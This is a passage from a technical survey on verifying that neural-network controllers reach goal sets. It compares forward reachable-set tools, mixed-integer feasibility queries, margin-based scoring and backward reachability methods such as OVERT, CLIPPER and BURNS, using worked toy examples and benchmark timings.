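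Sidrane and colleagues ran the same problem in NNV, a reachability tool that they had to adapt because it was built for continuous-time systems. NNV took 483 seconds, and its sets were too loose to prove the claim. Over the first 20 steps, the sets were up to 3 or 4 orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. By the last five steps, they had dimensions of around a million and no longer contained the true reachable set, probably because of numerical errors. Sets that don't contain the true reachable set can't prove that the policy reaches its goal, even if they lie inside the goal.

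Computing OVERT's reachable sets could also be slow. On a benchmark in which a rotating weight stabilises a cart, computing the sets for 15 steps took more than 18 hours with a controller of three layers of 100 units. A feasibility query settled the same property far faster.

Only the car benchmark has a goal. The sets for the largest network never intersected it, so by the second verdict above, the claim is false for every starting state. Once the sets are computed, an engineer can also check them against a different goal with almost no extra computation, whereas a feasibility query has to be solved again for each new question.

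### Splitting the initial set

If an enclosure does not fit in the goal, the tool can split the initial set into pieces and compute a separate sequence of enclosures for each one. The pieces need not all arrive at the same step. Policy A shows how much this can matter. Its runs from [2, 5] always span three units, so they cannot fit together even in the wider goal [−0.5, 1]. Four equal pieces each fit at some step:

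| Starting positions | Step | Positions at that step |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 2.75] | 2 | [0, 0.75] |
| [2.75, 3.5] | 3 | [−0.25, 0.5] |
| [3.5, 4.25] | 4 | [−0.5, 0.25] |
| [4.25, 5] | 4 | [0.25, 1] |

Together the four results prove that the run from each start is in the goal at some step. This is weaker than the claim that all runs are in the goal at the same step, which is false here. The weaker claim is easier to prove because the enclosures of different pieces can fit in the goal at different steps. The difference matters if something else happens at a fixed time, such as a docking port opening only at step 4. If the system only has to arrive by the deadline, the weaker claim is enough. If all the pieces pass at the same step, the stronger claim also follows. Splitting does not weaken an avoidance claim, because every piece has to stay out of the avoid set at every step.

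The verifier that Li and colleagues describe accepts a list of alternative conditions, so each piece can have its own step. An engineer could list "in the goal at step 1", "in the goal at step 2" and so on, and a piece would pass once the bounds proved one of these conditions for the whole piece.

Splitting also needs some slack in the goal. With the original goal [0, 1], policy A's run from 3 is at exactly 1 at step 2 and 0 at step 3. Runs from just above 3 are still above the goal at step 2, and runs from just below 3 are already below it at step 3. Any piece with 3 in its interior therefore fails, however small. A tool that keeps halving [2, 5] never cuts at exactly 3, so it never finishes, although cutting at 3 and 4 would prove the claim.

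Using smaller pieces reduces only the errors that shrink with the pieces. Suppose each step of policy A adds an error of 0.1 at each end, whatever the size of the piece, and the goal is again [−0.5, 1]. For the single start 3.8, the enclosure is [0.5, 1.1] at step 3 and [−0.6, 0.2] at step 4, and neither lies within the goal. A real disturbance, like wind, causes this kind of error. By contrast, the error from replacing a curve with straight lines shrinks, because a line follows a short stretch of curve more closely. In a smaller piece, more ReLUs also have inputs of only one sign, so the tool can treat them exactly. In preliminary trials with OVERT, Sidrane and colleagues found that splitting gave tighter sets.

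The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Cutting each of four coordinates into ten parts gives 10,000 pieces, although a tool can process them in parallel. Branch-and-bound methods save work by splitting only the pieces that have not yet passed. The simplest rule is to halve the box along its longest side. Li and colleagues usually cut the coordinate with the largest product of width and slope in the current linear bound, since that is likely to improve the bound most.

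### Splitting at later steps: *Closing the Loop*

A small initial set can spread out later, and splitting the initial set deals with this only indirectly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound method that can also split the set of possible states at a later step. CLIPPER represents the closed loop over the whole horizon as one graph, in which each state is an input to both the network and the dynamics, which together produce the next state.

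To use CROWN-style bounds on the whole graph, CLIPPER needs linear bounds for the dynamics as well as the network. It starts from upper and lower bounds on each nonlinear function at the points of a grid, then fits one linear function below them all and another above. If the two linear functions are too far apart, it cuts the region along a grid line and fits new ones to each part. It can also split on whether a particular ReLU is active. It chooses between the two kinds of split by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the final bound.

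CLIPPER first computes one-step boxes. If the goal or avoidance check fails at some step, it computes tighter multi-step bounds for that step and splits further where necessary. After a split, it recomputes the later one-step boxes separately for each part, because the bounds for one part cover only the trajectories that pass through that part.

#### Results on the benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, after converting the continuous-time models to discrete steps. Eight of the 12 claims to be verified are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. The team counts ten problems as solved because it includes the four false claims, for which CLIPPER only computed the reachable sets. By the same count, CORA, an established reachability tool, solved eight problems and immrax seven, while OVERTVerify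 (the software for OVERT), its successor OvertPoly and CROWN-Reach solved four each. The team ran all the tools themselves and checked the settings against those the tools' developers had used in competition.

Many of the 12 problems involve only avoidance. Four of the true claims require the system to reach a goal, and on these the picture is less favourable to CLIPPER. Times are in seconds:

| Problem | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
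|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Navigation, standard network | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | not supported | not supported |
| Navigation, robustly trained network | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | not supported | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 50 | no proof | no proof | not supported | not supported |

CORA was faster on all three problems that CLIPPER proved, and immrax and CROWN-Reach proved none of the four. Akinwande and colleagues think CORA was probably faster because of wrapping. In the Unicycle and Navigation problems, the set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER outputs axis-aligned boxes, while CORA uses zonotopes, which are more flexible shapes that can rotate with the set. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. But it did better on the larger avoidance problems. For example, it took 3.5 seconds to prove a six-dimensional attitude control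 claim that CORA could not prove.

In this version of the Unicycle problem, the network has 500 units and the goal positions form the same rectangle as for OVERT's car. A vehicle starting where OVERT's cars started can therefore provably reach that rectangle, given enough time and a suitable network. In the first pass, only 7 of the 500 units had inputs that could take either sign. Most of the looseness came from the dynamics, and on all 12 problems CLIPPER always split states rather than ReLUs.

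Akinwande and colleagues compared splitting at later steps with splitting only the initial set, allowing 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 times smaller in volume for the Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but took 15 to 25% more computing time.

#### Which claim the proof establishes

Akinwande and colleagues' definition of reaching allows different starting states to arrive at different steps, but their basic test requires the whole enclosure to lie in the goal at a single step. Passing the test is therefore sufficient but not necessary for reaching the goal. After a split, CLIPPER checks each part separately.

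If parts created at a later step may have different arrival steps, a disturbance further weakens the resulting claim. Wind could carry two trajectories from the same start into different parts, which could reach the goal at different steps. The proof would then show only that every trajectory reaches the goal at some step.

#### Stopping a car in time

An emergency braking system shows why separate arrival steps are useful. A network sets the braking force from camera images, and the car must stop before it hits an obstacle. The goal is zero speed, which a fast car reaches later than a slow one. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided the possible distances and speeds into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. For one version of the system, 3,868 of the 10,000 cells were left with neither a proof nor a failing simulation.

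Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these cells safe and left 2,752 unresolved. Their image-based experiments took 120 hours of GPU time. Some cells needed no analysis of the network, because drag alone stops the car in time if it is slow enough and far enough away.

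## Searching for the first step at which the goal condition holds

An engineer who only needs to know whether the policy reaches the goal can use feasibility queries instead of computing a tight reachable set for every step. The engineer can check one step at a time until finding a step at which no trajectory is outside the goal, or check all the steps in a single query. Checking one step at a time is simpler, but it fails to prove some true claims.

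### Writing the closed loop as constraints

The encoding starts by unrolling the closed loop, which means writing out a separate copy of its equations for each step. For policy B, the two-unit network, the copy for step t is

pₜ = ReLU(xₜ), qₜ = ReLU(xₜ − 1), xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − pₜ + qₜ.

Four copies, together with 2 ≤ x₀ ≤ 5, describe every four-step run from the initial set.

A mixed-integer solver accepts only linear constraints, but some of its variables may be restricted to 0 or 1. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, use such a variable, δ, to express a ReLU exactly. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then a = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

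a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, so a equals z. With δ = 0, the third becomes a ≤ 0, so a is 0 and z cannot be positive. Policy B needs at most two of these binary variables per step. The largest network in OVERT's experiments has 300 units and runs for 15 steps, so the encoding contains 4,500 ReLUs, but those whose input cannot change sign need no binary variable.

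The solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear program, and then tries 0 and 1 separately where necessary. With a fractional δ, the largest possible a is u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line that linear bound propagation uses. Narrow bounds l and u therefore reduce the solver's work. Sidrane and colleagues compute these bounds for every unit instead of using one large constant for all units.

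The dynamics need more preparation. In the car benchmark, the position changes by speed times the cosine of the heading. OVERT gives the cosine its own variable and rewrites the product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms, after shifting both factors to make them positive. Each remaining nonlinear function has a single input, and OVERT bounds it above and below with piecewise-linear functions. Where a curve bends upwards, its chords lie above it and its tangents below. For v = x² on [0, 2], a single chord gives v ≤ 2x, which is too high by up to 1, while two chords that meet at x = 1 are too high by at most 0.25. OVERT places the meeting points to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. It then raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound slightly, so that rounding errors don't put either on the wrong side of the curve.

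These bounds also introduce binary variables, but in Sidrane and colleagues' experiments the solving time depended much more on those from the network.

A feasibility search still needs OVERT's quick one-step boxes, but only to determine where these bounds have to hold. The solver's trajectory has to satisfy the linked constraints from step 0 onward, which rules out some of the states in those boxes.

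The last constraint is the negated property. Sidrane and colleagues have the solver minimise the constant 0, because any solution that satisfies the constraints is sufficient.

### "Always" and "eventually" side by side

To prove that a property P holds at every step, OVERT uses a procedure that its paper lists as Algorithm 4. In simplified form:

```
range = initial set
model = initial set as a constraint on x_0
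for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    bound the dynamics over range; add step t to model
    ask for a trajectory in model with x_t violating P
    if SAT: stop with "P not proved" and the trajectory
    range = box around the states one step after range
stop with "P holds at every step from 1 to T"
```

Sidrane and colleagues cover goals in one sentence. The procedure would be very similar, they write, except that "it would be checking for the first instance of the property holding". They print no algorithm for this, so the following version is a reconstruction from that sentence:

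```
range = initial set
model = initial set as a constraint on x_0
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    bound the dynamics over range; add step t to model
    ask for a trajectory in model with x_t outside the goal
    if UNSAT: stop with "all trajectories are in the goal at step t"
    range = box around the states one step after range
stop with "no conclusion"
```

The two procedures build the same model. An "always" proof needs UNSAT at all T steps, so it stops at the first SAT. The goal search instead continues after a SAT and stops at the first UNSAT, which completes the proof.

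The engineer can use the one-step boxes to skip some queries. If the box for a step does not touch the goal, every trajectory is outside the goal at that step, so the answer must be SAT. The remaining queries take more computation as the search goes on, because the query for step t contains t copies of the network. The queries in a search through 10 steps contain up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 copies in total.

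### What SAT and UNSAT mean for a goal

For the initial set [2, 5] and the goal [0, 1], the exact answers are:

| The solver looks for a trajectory outside the goal at | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| step 1 | SAT: start 5 is at 4 | SAT: start 5 is at 4 |
| step 2 | SAT: start 5 is at 3 | SAT: start 5 is at 3 |
| step 3 | SAT: start 5 is at 2 | SAT: start 5 is at 2 |
| step 4 | SAT: start 2 is at −2 | UNSAT |
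| all of steps 1 to 3 | SAT: start 5 | SAT: start 5 |
| all of steps 1 to 4 | UNSAT | UNSAT |

The step-by-step search succeeds for policy B at step 4, where the query is UNSAT. This proves the strongest form of arrival, in which all trajectories are in the goal at the same step. The result also holds if the model is an outer approximation.

An UNSAT answer at one step does not guarantee UNSAT at later steps. When policy A starts from [2, 2.5], all runs are in [0, 0.5] at step 2, so the query is UNSAT. At step 3 they are all in [−1, −0.5], and the query is SAT again. An engineer who tried only step 3, or who used binary search to find the first successful step, could miss the proof. Binary search is safe if no trajectory of the model can leave the goal, because an UNSAT answer then carries over to all later steps. A single query at the deadline is also enough in that case.

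A SAT answer at one step does not refute the claim that the policy reaches the goal by the deadline, even if the model is exact. For example, policy B's run from 5 is outside the goal at steps 1, 2 and 3 but inside it at step 4.

For Policy A, the search runs out of steps even though every run reaches the goal within four. Every single-step query is SAT, and extending the deadline would only add more SAT queries. These answers don't disprove that the policy reaches its goal, because the solver's examples come from different runs. The run starting from 5 is the example for the first three steps, and the run starting from 2 is the example for step 4.

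The same SAT answers can also come from a policy that fails. Akintunde and colleagues trained a network to cross a frozen lake, represented as a three-by-three grid with two holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Because the ice is slippery, it may move in the direction it chose or in either perpendicular direction. For each k from 1 to 10, they checked whether every run avoids the holes and is on the goal tile at step k. The answer was no each time, so no single step among the first ten works for every run. Every run might still reach the goal, but at different steps.

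No policy can guarantee arrival on this lake if a slip against the edge leaves the agent where it is. The starting corner has two edges, and any command can send the agent in three of the four directions, so at least one of those three runs into an edge. A single trajectory in which the agent hits an edge every time stays outside the goal at all ten steps, which refutes the claim.

### One query for all the steps

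To check whether every run reaches the goal within T steps, the engineer can use a joint query, in which the solver searches for a single run that is outside the goal at every step from 1 to T. If the result is UNSAT, every run reaches the goal by step T, though different runs may reach it at different steps. If the result is SAT and the model is exact, the claim is false. For policy A, the joint query is SAT for three steps and UNSAT for four, which proves that every run reaches the goal within four steps. The step-by-step search could not prove this.

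Akintunde and colleagues define bounded arrival recursively, which leads to the same query. Arrival within k steps means that every possible next state is either in the goal or guaranteed to reach it within k − 1 steps. Negating this gives a path whose next k states are all outside the goal.

The joint query also makes it easy to find the shortest deadline the policy can meet. A later deadline only adds constraints, so if the query is UNSAT for one deadline, it is UNSAT for every later one. The engineer can therefore try a long deadline first and keep halving the range. With an exact model, the smallest T that gives UNSAT is the worst arrival time over all starts, which is 4 for policy A.

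The engineer may also check only some of the steps. Removing constraints can only allow more trajectories, so an UNSAT answer for the chosen steps still proves that every trajectory reaches the goal by the last of them. For policy A, steps 2, 3 and 4 are enough, because starts in [2, 3] are in the goal at step 2, those in [3, 4] at step 3 and those in [4, 5] at step 4. If the engineer checks only one step, an UNSAT answer proves that all trajectories are in the goal at that step. Each added step makes a proof easier to obtain but weakens the claim.

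With an avoid set, a trajectory can also fail by entering that set before it reaches the goal. The solver checks for this with one extra query per step. The query for step t searches for a trajectory that is in the avoid set at step t and outside the goal at every step from 1 to t. If all of these queries and the joint query are UNSAT, every trajectory reaches the goal without first entering the avoid set, provided that no start is in the avoid set. With policy A and an obstacle at [2.4, 2.6], the extra query for step 1 is SAT, because the run from 3.5 lands on 2.5.

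### The cost of being outside the goal

A goal set is often a box, and being outside a box is a choice between alternatives. In the car benchmark, for example, the car is outside its goal if

x < −0.6 or x > 0.6 or y < −0.2 or y > 0.2.

A state is outside an n-dimensional box if it satisfies at least one of 2n inequalities, one for each face. The encoding adds a binary variable for each inequality and requires at least one variable to be 1, which enforces the corresponding inequality. A collision with a box-shaped obstacle is simpler to encode and needs no such variables, because the car is inside the obstacle when four inequalities all hold.

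A query about one step includes these four alternatives once. The joint query includes them at every step, so 10 steps give up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. In the Unicycle benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the goal also limits the heading and speed, which gives eight alternatives at each of 50 steps, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ combinations. These counts exclude the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

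The solver rarely has to examine every combination of choices. When the first few choices contradict the dynamics, it can discard every combination that begins with them. The one-step boxes rule out others in advance. For example, if the box for some step lies wholly to the right of the goal, the constraint for that step always holds and the engineer can delete it.

In theory, the joint query is not in a harder complexity class than an avoidance query. Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking a bounded "always" property of their systems is coNP-complete, which roughly means that a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find or rule out. Their argument relies on a failing run being a single path of limited length. It also applies to arrival by a deadline, because a run that misses the goal at every step is also such a path.

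The unrolled network and dynamics can take too long to solve even when the goal adds no alternatives. In the MountainCar benchmark, the car reaches its goal when its position is at least 0.5, so a single inequality describes being outside it. Chang and colleagues posed the joint query for a network with a single hidden unit that chooses between pushing left, idling and pushing right. Their solver needed more than 60,000 seconds for deadlines beyond 38 steps. Replacing the network with an equivalent three-leaf decision tree raised that limit to 64 steps. In CartPole, where the condition applies only to the final step, the solver exceeded the same time beyond 10 steps for every controller. They then computed a rectangle of reachable states every step or two, which is less precise but let them handle 200 steps of MountainCar and 25 of CartPole.

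#### States on the edge

Mixed-integer solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as x > 1. Akintunde and colleagues therefore require the property to use strict inequalities, so that its negation uses only non-strict ones. In the small system, the goal [0, 1] becomes the open interval (0, 1), and a run counts as outside if x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1. Policy A's run from 5 visits 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, so it never counts as arriving, and the joint query is SAT for every deadline.

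The engineer can instead check for x ≤ −0.001 or x ≥ 1.001. That query is UNSAT for four steps, but the result only proves arrival in a goal that is 0.001 wider at each end, which is not enough if the real limits are exactly 0 and 1.

### Breaking the joint query into shorter ones

OVERT's hybrid approach, which starts again from a new box every few steps, can also keep "always" queries short. Sidrane and colleagues describe this option, but their own queries were fast enough without it.

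Restarting in this way can make a joint goal query wrongly return SAT, because the box no longer shows which trajectories have already reached the goal. Under policy A, the states at step 2 fill [0, 3]. Restarting from this whole interval includes a trajectory at 0 that goes on to −1 and −2. That trajectory is outside the goal at steps 3 and 4, so the new query is SAT, even though the trajectory was in the goal at step 2.

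The tool can avoid this problem by restarting only from states that a trajectory can occupy without having reached the goal. For policy A, these are the states above 1 and up to 4 at step 1, up to 3 at step 2 and up to 2 at step 3. None are left at step 4, which proves that every run has reached the goal by then. Each query now covers one step, so the alternatives no longer multiply over the horizon. In two dimensions, however, the remaining states may surround the goal, and a single box around them would include the goal again. The tool would then need a separate box for each side, and the number of boxes could also grow.

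Akintunde and colleagues compared two other ways to handle alternatives. One puts all the alternatives into a single large mixed-integer problem, and the other creates a separate small problem for each combination. The number of small problems grows exponentially with the number of steps, but their tool can solve them in parallel and stop as soon as one has a solution. It also discards a combination without calling the solver if the bounds on the state already contradict it.

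On the frozen lake, the small problems were much faster to solve. Proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds with the large problem and about 10 seconds with the small ones. For ten steps, the large problem did not finish within an hour, while the small ones took about 111 seconds. The large problem needs bounds that cover all possible next tiles together, and these soon become too loose to be useful. In a small problem, the tool follows one sequence of outcomes from the single starting tile, so it can compute each next state exactly. Refuting the goal property was easier with both approaches, taking at most 31 seconds with the large problem and under half a second with the small ones.

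### OVERT's timings from 2021

Sidrane and colleagues solved the same benchmarks both with reachable sets and with feasibility queries. They also ran dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear constraints over real numbers, on two of the benchmarks. TORA is the cart with a rotating weight.

| Benchmark | Steps | ReLUs | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
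| Pendulum S1 | 25 | 50 | 99 s | 77 s | no result in 12 h |
| TORA T1 | 15 | 75 | 232 s | 79 s | 12,655 s |
| TORA T3 | 15 | 300 | over 18 h | under 9 min | not run |

Feasibility queries were reliably faster, usually by less than a factor of ten but by a factor of 10 to 100 on the TORA problems. To compute a set with n state coordinates, the solver must find 2n exact extremes, whereas for a query it needs only one solution or a proof that none exists. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the network's wide layers make the extremes especially hard to find. They recommend feasibility queries whenever the engineer does not need the sets themselves. In principle the queries can also prove more, because they avoid the looseness of the final box, but in these experiments both approaches proved the same number of properties.

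All three rows concern "always" properties, so they are only indirect evidence about goals. The negated TORA property, for example, has only two alternatives at each step, and OVERT checks one step at a time. Only the paper's three car problems have goals, and the cars miss them from every start. The 2021 experiments therefore include no successful proof, using feasibility queries, that a system reaches its goal, and no timing for a joint query that returned UNSAT.

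### Measuring how far inside the goal a run gets

Another way to check all the steps together is to turn the goal condition into a number. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives each state a margin that is positive inside the goal and negative outside. For the goal [0, 1], the margin is the smaller of x and 1 − x. A run's score is its largest margin over the permitted steps, so a positive score means the run reached the goal. Under policy A, the run from 3.5 visits 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with margins of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so it scores 0.5 and has reached the goal.

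Every run arrives if the lowest score over all starts is positive. This is the joint claim, since each run may achieve its largest margin at a different step. The step-by-step search takes the minimum and the maximum in the opposite order. At each step it finds the lowest margin of any run, and it succeeds if this is positive at some step. In general,

max over steps of (min over starts of the margin) ≤ min over starts of (max over steps of the margin).

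For policy A with four steps, the left side is −1, reached at step 3, when some runs are at −1 and others at 2. The right side is 0. The step-by-step search therefore fails by a wide margin, while the worst runs in the joint test land exactly on the edge of the goal.

Minimum and maximum are easy to build from ReLUs. For example, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Hashemi and colleagues add such layers to the end of the unrolled closed loop, which gives one large network that maps the starting state to the score. Any tool that bounds the output of a ReLU network can then check the goal. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) lists two common ways to verify reach-avoid claims: computing the reachable sets, and adding the property as extra layers and checking feasibility.

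Hashemi and colleagues used this method to prove that two systems reach their goals. In the first, which has two state variables, every run had to enter a target region between steps 75 and 100 and avoid two other regions throughout. The second, which has three state variables, had to do the same between steps 35 and 50. They analysed each network both exactly and approximately. The scores below also account for the margins to the avoided regions.

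| System | Analysis | Range of scores | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, 100 steps | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | yes | 1,167 s |
| Two variables, 100 steps | approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | no | 35 s |
| Three variables, 50 steps | exact | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | yes | 1,903 s |
| Three variables, 50 steps | approximate | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | no | 43 s |

The approximate analysis was more than 30 times faster, but its error was larger than the margin by which the runs succeed. An exact analysis can also refute a claim. Hashemi and colleagues proved in 2,369 seconds that a simpler system met its requirement to visit four regions in order. When they moved the time window for the last visit one step later, the exact analysis found in 1,023 seconds that some starts fail.

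These proofs apply to models that are neural networks. Hashemi and colleagues trained these networks on a million sampled transitions for the two-variable system and 1.35 million for the three-variable one. They do not bound the difference between the networks and the original equations, so the proofs do not apply to the equations. OVERT's bounds on the dynamics avoid this problem. According to Chaudhury and colleagues, exact methods take so much computation that engineers often use relaxed ones, which are faster but may fail to prove a true claim.

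The score also lets an engineer prove arrival by simulation, if there is a limit on how quickly the score changes from one start to another. For policy A with the wider goal [−0.5, 1] and a deadline of five steps, the lowest score is 0.25, as in the run from 3.75. Moving the start by some distance changes the score by at most that distance. If the engineer divides [2, 5] into 13 equal pieces, each is about 0.23 wide. The runs from the ends of each piece score at least 0.25, so every start in the piece scores above zero. Simulating the runs from the 14 end points therefore proves the claim for all starts.

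Hashemi and colleagues use this method for networks with smooth units instead of ReLUs. They compute an upper limit on how quickly the score can change and divide the initial set further wherever the pieces are too large. For a model of a quadrotor that had to reach one of two regions within 20 steps while avoiding a third, they started with 64 pieces, most of which took about 40 minutes each. When they tried the method on nonlinear equations instead of neural or linear models, the computed limits were too high to give a conclusive result.

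## Working backwards from the goal set

The methods so far all need an initial set. An engineer who wants to know which initial states succeed would have to guess a set, attempt the proof, and guess again if it fails. Working backwards from the goal instead produces a set of initial states from which the policy is guaranteed to reach the goal. If someone later proposes an initial set, the engineer only has to check whether it lies inside the computed set.

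Working backwards can also help when forward sets have grown too loose. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward tool that encloses all possible positions in one convex shape must include the space between the two routes, including the obstacle. A backward tool looks for states from which the robot would hit the obstacle, and in this example it finds none in the initial set. The same looseness can make a goal proof fail, because the forward tool must also track the states between the two routes.

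Forward and backward analysis would give the same answer if a tool could compute both exactly. Every state reachable from the initial set after t steps is in the goal exactly when the initial set contains only states whose t-step outcomes are all in the goal.

### Must-reach and may-reach sets

With next(x, t) again standing for the states possible t steps after x, the two kinds of backward set for a target X are

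must-reach(X, t) = {x : next(x, t) ⊆ X},

may-reach(X, t) = {x : next(x, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅}.

The first requires every outcome to be in the target, the second at least one. In a deterministic model the two sets are the same. For the goal [0, 1] they are:

| Steps before the goal | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | [2, 3] | [0, 3] |
| 3 | [3, 4] | [0, 4] |
| 4 | [4, 5] | [0, 5] |

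Policy B's sets grow because a run that arrives early stays in the goal. Its four-step set contains the initial set [2, 5], so all its runs are in the goal at step 4. Policy A's sets only move along the line, and none of them is wide enough to contain [2, 5].

However, the union of policy A's four sets is [1, 5], which contains [2, 5], so the run from each start is in the goal at some step. Sidrane and Tumova (2024) use this test for deterministic systems in *BURNS*. The policy reaches the goal within k steps if the initial set lies in the union of the backward sets for steps 1 to k.

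With disturbances, the union test can fail even though every trajectory reaches the goal. In the looser model of policy A, with steps between 0.9 and 1, the must-reach sets are [1, 1.9], [2, 2.8], [3, 3.7] and [4, 4.6], with gaps between them. A run from 2.9 is between 0.9 and 1.1 after two steps and between −0.1 and 0.2 after three, so it is not certain to be in the goal at either step.

The engineer can close the gaps by building the set one step at a time. The set starts as the goal, and each round adds every state whose possible next states all lie in the set so far. This gives [0, 1.9], [0, 2.8], [0, 3.7], [0, 4.6] and, after five rounds, [0, 5.5]. The last interval contains [2, 5], so every trajectory that starts in [2, 5] reaches the goal within five steps, the same deadline that the joint feasibility query gave for this model. The rule applies Akintunde and colleagues' recursive definition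 of arrival to sets instead of single states.

### Why the approximation changes direction

A backward proof has to show that the initial set fits inside the computed set, so the tool may make the computed set too small but never too large. A computed set that is guaranteed to lie inside the true one is called an inner approximation. In a forward proof, the tool can safely make the computed set too large, because that set has to fit inside the goal.

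Suppose a tool returns the outer approximation [−0.2, 5.4] for policy B's four-step set, when the true set is [0, 5]. The initial set [2, 5.3] fits inside the approximation, so the tool would report a proof. But the run from 5.3 is at 1.3 at step 4, outside the goal. The inner approximation [0.2, 4.8] can't cause this error. It omits the initial state 5, which does reach the goal, but the only consequence is that the tool can't prove success for an initial set containing 5.

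For an avoid set, the tool instead needs an outer approximation, which includes every state in the may-reach set. An inner approximation could leave out a starting state that leads to a collision.

Loosening the model shrinks the must-reach set and enlarges the may-reach set, and both changes are safe. For policy A, the exact one-step set is [1, 2]. If the model allows steps between 0.9 and 1, the must-reach set shrinks to [1, 1.9] and the may-reach set grows to [0.9, 2], because extra outcomes make it harder for all of them to land in the target and easier for at least one to. Bounds on the dynamics like OVERT's therefore work for both sets. But the tool cannot draw a box around the must-reach set, as forward tools do with their sets, because the box may again include starts that fail.

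### Why a network is hard to invert

Rober and colleagues give two reasons why tools cannot simply run a network backwards. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input at or below 0, so tracing an output of 0 backwards gives an infinitely large set of inputs. The weight matrices may also have no inverse. For example, a unit that computes x − y outputs 1 for the inputs (1, 0), (2, 1) and (100, 99). Researchers have designed invertible networks, but Rober and colleagues wanted a method that did not restrict the choice of controller.

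They solve this by analyzing the network only in the forward direction. They first ignore the network and compute a box around all states from which some permitted command leads to the goal. Within that box, they encode the network and the dynamics, require the next state to be in the goal, and find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate of the current state. If policy A's commands could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the box for the goal [0, 1] would be [−1, 2]. Adding the actual policy narrows it to [1, 2].

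The resulting boxes are outer approximations, which Rober and colleagues use to prove avoidance. They note that proving the system reaches a goal requires inner approximations. Everett and colleagues had already derived these, but for linear dynamics.

Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, do compute inner sets for nonlinear dynamics, but to answer a different question. They add a correction to the network's command and look for states from which some sequence of corrections leads to the goal. They list the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that can occur. The network is linear for each combination, so a constrained zonotope (a zonotope restricted by linear equations) can represent that piece exactly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using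 Hybrid Zonotopes*, had represented the whole network with a single set that includes 0-or-1 variables, but many of the combinations that set allows never occur.

In an example from Zhang, Winn and colleagues, a network with two layers of five units steers a car towards a small target. From one start in the computed set, the car misses the target at step 10 under the network alone but hits it with the computed corrections. Membership in the set therefore does not prove that the network reaches the goal unaided.

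### BURNS: growing a box until a run fails

Sidrane and Tumova believe that BURNS, which they presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2026, is the first algorithm to compute inner backward sets for nonlinear systems with network controllers. They adapted it from tests of image classifiers, which measure how far a picture of a cat can change before the network might stop labelling it a cat. BURNS measures how far a successful start can move before its run might miss the goal. For k steps it works as follows:

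1. Draw a start from a region chosen by the engineer, simulate k steps, and keep the start if the run ends in the goal.
2. Ask a mixed-integer solver for the nearest start from which a k-step trajectory ends outside the goal or on its edge. The solver uses the loosened dynamics.
3. Every closer start must succeed, so keep the ball with this radius around the sample. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the ball is a box with equal sides.
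4. Repeat with more samples and take the union of the boxes.

For policy A and k = 4, the exact set is [4, 5]. The run from 4.3 ends at 0.3. The nearest start whose run ends on the edge of the goal set is 4, which is 0.3 away, so the box around 4.3 is [4, 4.6]. A second sample at 4.8 gives the box [4.6, 5], and the two boxes cover the whole set.

With steps loosened to between 0.9 and 1, the sample at 4.3 gives the same box, but the sample at 4.8 gives no box because its run could now end at 1.2. Loosening the dynamics can only bring the nearest failing start closer, so the box may shrink but stays valid. As in OVERT, the tool has to rely on the solver's guaranteed bound, which here is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failing start.

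Once BURNS has the boxes for every step, it applies the union test by using the solver to search the initial set for a start outside all of them. An UNSAT result proves that every start reaches the goal. A start on the edge of a box counts as outside it, so the boxes have to overlap. For policy A, the two-step and three-step sets [2, 3] and [3, 4] only touch, so the solver would return 3 as an uncovered start.

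Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot that moves in a plane at constant speed. A network with three layers of 10 units sets the robot's heading, and the goal is a rectangle two units wide and one unit high. They worked backwards for seven steps and used random samples to estimate how much of the true backward set the boxes covered.

| Samples per step | Total time | Covered at step 7 | Covered over all steps | Proof for the first initial set |
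|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 34% | 59% | no |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 64% | 88% | yes |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 80% | 94% | yes |

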